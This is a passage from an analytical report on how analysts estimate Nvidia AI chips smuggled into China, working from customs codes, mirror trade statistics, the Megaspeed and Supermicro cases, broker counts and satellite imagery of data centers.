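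A chip's customs code can also change along its route. The chip might leave Taiwan on a board under 8473.30, go into a server in Malaysia, and leave Malaysia under 8471.50 with Malaysia as its new country of origin. An analyst who adds up shipments under both codes counts the chip twice, and one who follows a single code loses track of it when the code changes.

Analysts can roughly estimate the mix of AI and ordinary servers from the imports' price per kilogram. Dell's XE9680, a server with eight AI chips, weighs a little over 100 kilograms and sold for about $260,000 in 2024, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Edge Malaysia. That is around $2,400 per kilogram. If ordinary servers cost $400 per kilogram and a month's imports under 8471.50 average $1,000 per kilogram, AI servers make up 30 percent of the weight and 72 percent of the value. But if ordinary servers cost $600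 per kilogram, the AI share of the value drops to 53 percent, so the method depends heavily on a price the analyst has to guess.

### Mirror statistics

A shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's statistics and an import in the other's. Analysts can compare the two entries, a method known as mirror statistics. If Taiwan recorded $1 billion in server exports to Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $700 million in server imports from Taiwan, smuggling could explain the $300 million gap, but so could several ordinary features of trade.

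One analyst put Malaysia's imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) at $6.45 billion for January to April 2025, with about $2.7 billion of that in April. The figure appears in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, a repost on the chip industry forum SemiWiki.

Converting the total to a number of chips requires a price per chip. Dell's server costs $32,500 per H100, including each chip's share of the rest of the machine. For newer chips, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* reports from Malaysian trade records that the cloud company Megaspeed imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300s in November 2025 for about $787 million, or $44,900 each. At these two prices, $6.45 billion would buy between 144,000 and 198,000 chips. Because no customs code isolates AI chips, some of the money probably bought other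 hardware. If a third of the money went to other hardware, the range falls to between 96,000 and 132,000.

The higher GB300 price implies fewer chips but more total compute in H100 equivalents (H100e), because each GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. If all the money bought H100s, Malaysia imported 198,000 H100e. If it all bought chips like the GB300, the figure is about 360,000 H100e. The GB300 stands in here for earlier Blackwell chips, since it wasn't yet shipping in early 2025.

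Now suppose that every one of these chips went exactly where its papers said. Malaysia's figures could still differ from its suppliers' for at least four reasons:

- Valuation: countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. If these add 2 percent, Malaysia's total would exceed its suppliers' by $126 million, the price of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 chips.
- Timing: goods that leave at the end of one month may clear customs in the next. A week's delay at April's rate would shift about $630 million, or 14,000 to 19,000 chips, into May.
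- Transit: the exporter may record a stopover as the destination. Singapore's home affairs ministry said that companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia without their entering the Singapore market, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.
- Re-export: Malaysia may lawfully send some of the hardware on to a third country, which then records Taiwan as its origin, so that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia match nobody's final imports.

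Invoices to Singapore can also be confusing, because many buyers handle their purchases there but take delivery elsewhere. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a senior Singaporean official who said that chips physically shipped to the country accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

Mirror statistics are also poorly suited to detecting the kind of diversion that most worries American officials. If a company lawfully imports chips from Taiwan into Malaysia and then smuggles them to China, Taiwan's and Malaysia's figures for the first shipment agree. The second shipment may appear in no statistics, or in both Malaysia's and China's under a false description. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected smugglers to find it easier to work from countries with busy cargo airports or ports and large electronics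 exports to China. A few extra pallets would also be hardest to notice in those countries' trade totals.

Trade trends are weaker evidence. TrendForce cites an observation that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia began to rise after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rise is consistent with diversion to China, but also with a boom in Malaysian data centers, some of which Chinese customers lawfully rent. To tell these explanations apart, investigators have to compare the hardware a company imported with the hardware in its buildings.

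### The Megaspeed gap

Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba, and American rules permit such rentals outside China, according to Thairath Online. According to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 GPUs by November 2025. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwells, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China.

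Nvidia had visited 12 Megaspeed facilities in three countries and sent its inventory to US officials. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. But its staff had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That left 50,000 chips unaccounted for, which Epoch AI estimates are worth about $1.7 billion and equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. If all of them had reached China, they would make up about 6 percent of ChinaTalk's in-country total.

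The gap means that Nvidia's inventory was incomplete or the customs count was too high, but it doesn't prove that any chips went to China. Timing could explain some of the gap, since the 17,544 GB300s arrived in the same month that Nvidia declared everything in place. If they all arrived after the inspections, they account for about a third of it. The rest could have been in storage. In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it declined to say how many chips they held.

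Given the breakdown by model, any innocent explanation must place more chips in storage. Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange whose site relayed the story. If so, roughly 80,000 of the 86,000 catalogued chips must have been older models, yet the customs data show fewer than 68,000 older chips arriving. The two counts therefore don't cover quite the same hardware, perhaps because Nvidia visited three countries and the customs data cover two. On these figures, more than 60,000 Blackwells were outside the data centers, so subtracting one total from the other may understate how many chips the warehouses had to contain.

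Other evidence has made Nvidia's account harder to accept. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts that the Commerce Department later allowed. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that the GB300s arrived five months after that date. Server makers may have delivered chips that Nvidia had sold them earlier, which would be consistent with its claim, but Nvidia hasn't said so publicly.

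Data centre space is also a problem. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* reports that Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had given another tenant 68.4 megawatts of Malaysian capacity meant for Megaspeed. If that figure is IT power, it would have been enough for about 46,000 chips at the 1,470 watts per chip that Epoch AI derived from CoreWeave's prospectus, or fewer Blackwells, which need more power. Chips waiting in a warehouse for that building would have been an ordinary explanation in late 2025, but it became less convincing once the building went to another tenant.

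Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It told Bloomberg on 23 December 2025 that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out several inspections in the previous six months. The ministry said in November 2026 that it had never cleared the company and that its visits were routine monitoring. That month, Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* noted that the company still had not disclosed how many GPUs it owned, or which models. A census that lists serial numbers and locations could mostly settle whether Megaspeed diverted chips, if outsiders can check it.

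Investigators have since found more reasons for suspicion, but nobody has publicly accounted for the 50,000 chips. In early 2026 Indonesian police, acting on an FBI request, searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). An unnamed Indonesian official told the newspaper that investigators believed much of the company's hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. In a report carried by NDTV, *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), Reuters reported that ImportGenius shipment records show the subsidiary imported H100s and other Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. Those records can't confirm that any of it was flown to China.

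American authorities have opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed but announced no charges in their joint statement, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department's rule cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not state that a diversion occurred.

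A week later, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had delivered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, since found in a Shanghai data center, to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. This is the best physical evidence so far of the route from Malaysia to China. Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers, which, unlike customs codes, identify a particular machine. It didn't name the customer, but The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Even if the rack was Megaspeed's, it would account for only 72 of the 50,000 missing chips. Epoch AI's model sensibly allows for anything from zero diversion upwards.

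### From Mumbai to Russia

Customs records trace re-exports much better when the re-export is legal in the country it leaves, because the exporter has no reason to hide it. In October 2024 Bloomberg used data from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD to follow AI servers from Malaysia through India to Russia. The United States and the European Union restrict such exports to Russia, but India does not apply their sanctions.

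Between April and August 2024, Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported 1,111 Dell XE9680 servers to Main Chain and I.S., two Russian trading companies. The customs code, 8471.50, would not have distinguished them from ordinary servers, but the shipment records listed the model, and the specifications for 998 of the servers confirmed that they had H100 chips. At eight chips per server, that makes about 8,000 H100s, or nearly 8,900 if the other servers had them too.

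The published figures are consistent with one another. At the average price of $260,000, the 1,111 servers cost $289 million, close to the reported total of $300 million. Documents for at least 834 of them list Malaysia as the country of origin, and Indian data show 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia between March and August. The difference of 296 servers, or about 2,400 chips, isn't by itself evidence of further diversion, because those servers may have stayed with Indian customers or left after August.

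The records also name the companies involved in each border crossing. Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered the servers from Malaysia, with Dell's Singapore branch as the supplier, and Shreya later exported them. It remains unclear how the servers passed from Dell's subsidiary to Shreya, because a sale inside India leaves no customs record. That sale matters most for establishing who broke a rule. Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and takes action against partners who ignore export controls.

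Shreya didn't respond to Bloomberg, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* also records no response. The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya on 30 October 2024, two days after Bloomberg's story ran. Such sanctions may only change which companies appear on later customs declarations. Shreya had earlier sold hardware to two other Russian companies, Lanprint and Silkway, but stopped two months before the US sanctioned them. It then began selling to Main Chain, a company formed only in January 2023.

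### How close a consignee is to a building

The consignee is the most useful field in a shipment record for someone planning a halt, but the address listed with it is often an office. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary is listed on the fifth floor of a building in South Jakarta. When The Straits Times went there in November 2026, the company wasn't on the tenant list. A receptionist said it worked from another company's office, and an employee there said it also rented space at an industrial estate in Cikarang, West Java, which the reporters had not learned from a customs form. Main Chain is a wholesaler, so the Russian records probably leave out at least one later sale before the servers reached whoever runs them.

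Governments face the same difficulty even with their own customs data. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers so that the authorities could monitor how they use the chips. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, companies have needed one to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, but more than a year later the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether any of Megaspeed's chips had left. Permit records cover only exporters who apply, which presumably excludes smugglers.

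American licensing may add better records. On 19 November 2026, the United States tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia, and Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Recorded imports should fall in those countries and rise elsewhere if the trade moves. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird proposed a more direct remedy, a registry in which exporters would report each sale and the Commerce Department would track who owns controlled chips abroad. Combined with random inspections, the registry could link individual chips to locations, which import declarations only occasionally do.

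Inside China, trade data cover much less of the stock. Lawful imports make up a quarter of ChinaTalk's in-country total, and Chinese customs would have recorded them among ordinary computers and parts. Smuggled chips enter with false papers or none. Chips from Chinese companies, half the total, never cross China's border as finished products. Customs records can at best capture some of their foreign components, such as memory from Korea.

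## Estimating smuggled chips from court cases and market reports

Estimates of smuggled chips are very uncertain because analysts see only the chips that appear in indictments and newspaper investigations, and have to guess what share of the total those represent. For example, 1,000 known chips would mean a total of about 4,000 if one in four smuggled chips is found, or about 10,000 if one in ten is.

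Epoch AI's April 2026 study makes this kind of calculation alongside a second one. The diversion estimate starts from known cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains outside China, while the resale estimate starts from the brokers who sell restricted chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should be roughly equal.

### From known cases to a total

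The diversion estimate starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s. Servers from Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory (111,000 H100e) make up nine-tenths of the compute.

Some of these chips may never have reached China, and some of the allegations may be wrong. Epoch AI therefore assumes that 50 to 100 percent of the Supermicro servers and 0 to 100 percent of Megaspeed's missing chips arrived. The middle of each range gives 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed, and the ten smaller cases add 28,000, for a total of 190,000. Epoch AI then subtracts roughly 20 percent for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 152,000.

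The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that has been discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is about 25 percent.

| Detection rate | Total from all 282,000 alleged H100e | Total from 152,000 after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.52 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 608,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 253,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 190,000 |

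The full simulation, which varies every input at once, has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as in the right-hand column, gives almost the same range, so this guessed rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

The table has a row for 60 percent because Epoch AI gives the upper end of its detection range as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note. The model probably used 60 percent. The study models the number of brokers with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high values, whose median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. If the detection rate follows the same kind of curve, a range of 10 to 60 percent has a median of 24.5 percent, which matches the figure in the note. A range of 10 to 80 percent would have a median of 28 percent.

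The 25 percent figure is based on an analogy with financial crime, where Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments that they can no longer stop. That seems right, but the analogy is loose because nobody can audit a random sample of Chinese data centers to find out what investigators normally miss, as a tax office can with tax returns.

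The estimate also depends on whether the detection rate refers to schemes or to chips. Suppose there are ten schemes of 1,000 chips each and one of 90,000, and investigators find only the largest. They have detected 9 percent of the schemes but 90 percent of the chips. If large schemes are easier to notice, a detection rate taken from counts of offenders will make the estimated total too high.

### How much depends on one indictment

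The Supermicro case accounts for half of the alleged total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the company: Wally Liaw, a co-founder, Steven Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says one company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. But prosecutors give a figure for only part of the flow into China, at least $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks of spring 2025. At the case's average H100e per dollar, that is 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the 141,000 listed for the case.

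Epoch AI counts more than the $510 million because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China and that the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many. Electricity figures support the allegation about capacity. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm and that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, while Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity. The wattage is plausible, since CoreWeave's prospectus implies 1,470 watts per chip, and 80,000 chips at that rate would draw 118 megawatts.

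Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports. Supermicro is not a defendant. Even convictions might not establish how many servers reached China, because a jury can find that the defendants conspired to send them without deciding how many arrived.

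Without this case, the 152,000 H100e in the discounted column would fall to 67,000, and the total at a 25 percent detection rate would fall from 608,000 to about 270,000. A single indictment therefore more than doubles the result. Any estimate that divides by a fixed detection rate has this weakness, because at 25 percent each chip that investigators find adds four to the total. Discovering a very large scheme should also make analysts consider whether investigators are finding more than a quarter of the smuggled chips.

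### Counting sellers

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so brokers advertise and reporters can count them. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. The resale route turns such counts into a yearly total:

*smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips sold per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through brokers*

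For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that 38 to 150 sellers each sold 204 to 12,000 smuggled chips. Both ranges come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Treating each range as a lognormal distribution gives medians of about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, or 117,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that brokers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to 143,000.

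The possible totals run from 7,800 chips, if both inputs are at their low ends, to 1.8 million, if both are at their high ends. How often a simulation produces such extremes depends on how it models differences between sellers. Drawing one sales volume for all 75 sellers makes the interval far too wide, because one high draw would make every seller a wholesaler. Drawing a separate volume for each seller makes the interval too narrow, because the high and low draws largely cancel out. Epoch AI compromises by giving each seller its own volume and then moving all of them up or down together.

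Sales volume per seller is the weakest input and the main uncertainty in this method. A few dozen interviews can't establish whether a typical broker sells hundreds of chips a year or thousands. Grunewald and Fist found that news reports implied an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year, which is the bottom of the range they adopted. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips a year, about an eighth of the 117,000 above. Their range goes much higher because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some sellers described orders of hundreds every month. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders.

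Advertisements provide a rough check on estimates of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in 2024 and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies a little under 100,000 chips in total if the other listings were similar. But some listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same stock. Grunewald and Fist sensibly treat the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

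Fewer reporters counted sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range for the number of sellers to 20 to 200. It also allows for bigger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one firm. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

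### What averaging does

Epoch AI combines the routes by averaging a random draw from each, giving more weight to diversion because its cases have specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using ChinaTalk's figures for the other chips in China, the smuggled share would be 18 percent at the low end, a third at the median and 54 percent at the high end.

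The combined median is nearer to the resale figure even though diversion has more weight, and the combined low end is above both of the original low ends. A simplified case shows why. Suppose each route independently gives 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million with equal probability. The average is 200,000 only if both routes give 200,000, so the chance of that result drops from one in three to one in nine. The highest result becomes rarer in the same way, and the interval narrows. The median also rises, from 500,000 to 650,000, because one high draw raises the average more than one low draw reduces it.

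This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two routes' estimates are independent. If the errors always went in the same direction, an equally weighted average would have an interval from about 205,000 (the average of the two low ends) to 1.95 million (the average of the two high ends).

The two routes share some evidence. Five of the 12 cases appear in both, though they amount to only 9,200 H100e, and the Financial Times' billion dollars may also include servers from the Supermicro case. This overlap doesn't cause double counting, because both routes are meant to measure the same chips and Epoch AI doesn't add them together. An error shared by both routes would be more serious. One possible source is the guess both make about how many of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100e each. Epoch AI assumes half for Supermicro and 55 percent for the Financial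 Times' billion. If only a quarter of Supermicro's 80,000 chips were Blackwells, the estimate for that case would fall from 141,000 to 110,000 H100e, and the resale figure would probably be too high for the same reason.

The errors are probably independent in part, so the true uncertainty should lie between the published interval and the wider one. The difference between the two matters most at the low end. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total is above 300,000 H100e, but if the diversion results are roughly lognormal, they alone imply about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

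### Three related estimates

The two other public estimates are somewhat lower. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions of the CNAS figures and the number of chips from ChinaTalk's estimate.

| Estimate | Years | Chips (median) | H100e (median and 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
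| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from Epoch AI's higher estimate of the number of chips, and about half from its assumption that the chips were more powerful (1.42 H100e per chip instead of 1.20).

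ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS estimate for 2024, which CNAS rounds to 140,000 chips. It counted each of those 140,000 chips as one H100e. Epoch AI's conversion gives a lower figure because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s. Using it would reduce ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 H100e to 415,000.

ChinaTalk also revised its 2025 estimate after the Supermicro indictment. Its simulation had given a median of 240,000 H100e, which rose 30 percent to 312,000 when ChinaTalk raised the lower limit on smuggling. The same case more than doubles the simplified diversion estimate above. ChinaTalk's estimate changed less because it already assumed a large hidden market.

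These estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's resale route uses the CNAS figures for sellers. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist, who wrote the CNAS estimate, gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was 11 times as high. Even then, they gave only a 20 percent chance that cloud companies placing large orders were a major source of smuggled chips in 2024. The Megaspeed allegations, if true, would be an example of smuggling through such a company.

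Trade data offer a check that doesn't rely on brokers or indictments. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 100,000 chips, or about a fifth of Epoch AI's chip count, through Malaysia alone. Ordinary differences between customs systems may explain some of the gap.

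### New cases and rival claims

Cases have continued to surface since Epoch AI published its study. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is $35,000 per chip, so the whole scheme would amount to about 8,500 H100s, or 3 percent of Epoch AI's alleged total. The shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. This delay is more informative than the scheme's size, because it means detection rates for recent years should keep rising as old schemes come to light.

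China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to EconoTimes, the indictment alleges that only 74 of the servers entered China. Counting all 130 would overstate the flow by three-quarters. Epoch AI's delivery discounts are meant to correct this kind of error. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the authorities discovered the scheme during a drug investigation, so detection sometimes depends on luck.

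A much larger allegation could change the estimate substantially. Two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how far these overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Most were H100s and H200s, so they would come to about 240,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's whole list. If they are all additional and get the same 20 percent discount, the simplified diversion estimate rises from 608,000 to about 1.4 million at a 25 percent detection rate. But that rate would be harder to defend with so many chips already exposed. At 50 percent, the total would be 690,000, close to Epoch AI's published median.

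SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis puts restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts and claims that the US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone, but servers also need power for processors, memory and fans. At 1,470 watts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about a million chips, or 1.4 million H100e at Epoch AI's average per chip. That falls just inside Epoch AI's interval, and SemiAnalysis's figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

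Nvidia long disputed that much smuggling was taking place. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that AI servers were too big to smuggle, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In December 2026 he conceded at a Senate hearing that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". If Nvidia can't track its chips that far, its earlier lack of evidence was never a good reason to think that few were smuggled.

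Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. The simplified diversion estimate of 608,000 H100e falls to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and rises to about 780,000 if all of them did. Grunewald reports Huang's claim that Nvidia "counted every one", but a count by inspectors isn't conclusive. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers that prosecutors say had already gone to China.

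### Almost no addresses

Someone planning a halt would learn very little from these estimates about where the chips are. The resale route relies on counting sellers, and the diversion route on tracking chips as they leave lawful supply chains. In the Lui case, the published records trace the 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur and then to China, without naming a place there. The Justice Department says the Supermicro defendants discussed delivery locations in China, but it hasn't published them. American investigators may therefore have some addresses that independent analysts don't.

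Chinese procurement records name some buyers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report from the American research organisation C4ADS, used government records to identify universities that acquired restricted Nvidia chips. The report traced only 56 chips this way, worth $1.7 million, for July 2025 to January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Epoch AI estimates that about 8,000 times as many chips were smuggled through 2025.

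Financing documents occasionally identify a larger user. According to Chinese filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Even an accurate filing may identify only the parties to a lease. There could also be many sites to find. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that size, 466,000 chips would require between 1,500 and 2,300 orders, each possibly for a different building.

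## Measuring a data center from satellite images

Analysts can estimate how many chips a large data center holds by counting the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and estimating how much heat it can remove. Nearly all the power a data center uses turns into heat, and most operators put the equipment that removes it on the roof or beside the building. At the 1,470 watts per chip that CoreWeave's prospectus implies, 100,000 chips need about 147 megawatts. Three hundred chips need less than half a megawatt, which a large office building could supply without looking any different from above.

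For someone planning a halt, satellite images have an advantage over sales accounts, customs forms and indictments because they show where a data center is. They are less useful for estimating a national total, since analysts have to find each site before they can measure it, and the method only works on large sites.

### What each resolution shows

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, while companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell sharper ones, down to 30 centimetres or less. A large cooling fan, about 5.5 metres across, is smaller than one pixel at ten metres, but spans 11 pixels at 50 centimetres and 18 at 30 centimetres. Smaller cooling units have fans roughly a metre wide, which span only about three pixels even at 30 centimetres.

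The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer for identifying equipment. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so analysts tend to follow construction with free images and buy sharper ones when there is equipment to count.

Free satellite images can show when builders clear land and add roofs, so analysts can use them to check company announcements. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only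 nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for an initial phase. An analyst who relied on the first date would have counted the capacity more than a year early.

Satellite images are better for confirming a data center's location than for finding it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most searches begin with news reports, company announcements, social media posts or existing databases. In one case, researchers read in the New York Times that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers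 without such leads, because the buildings may look too much like other large, shed-like buildings.

### Cooling, generators and a substation

Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The most informative is external cooling equipment, which usually appears as rectangular units with round fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, look like long boxes in a row beside the building and have no fans. The substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, is typically a grey yard full of metal frames and cables.

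No single feature is enough to identify a data center. A nearby substation may serve another customer, and a warehouse can have the same broad, pale roof, although it usually has trucks and loading bays along its sides. Design also varies between countries. In China, operators often put the substation inside a plain rectangular building, so an analyst may have to look for the cables coming out of it.

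Analysts can also roughly estimate a site's power from its generators and substations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility published an annotated image listing the capacity of one planned substation as 150 megawatts. FAS inferred that a third substation, about the same size, could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's announcements. But FAS could make this inference only because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation. Backup generators are less reliable. Operators often install enough to cover a site's peak load, but some install far fewer, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

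### From fans to H100e

Cooling equipment allows a more systematic estimate. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water and have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils of refrigerant and have many small fans. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat each type can remove, given visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

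*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

*total H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip*

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. It lies between 1 and the site's peak PUE, which is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for other operators. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers.

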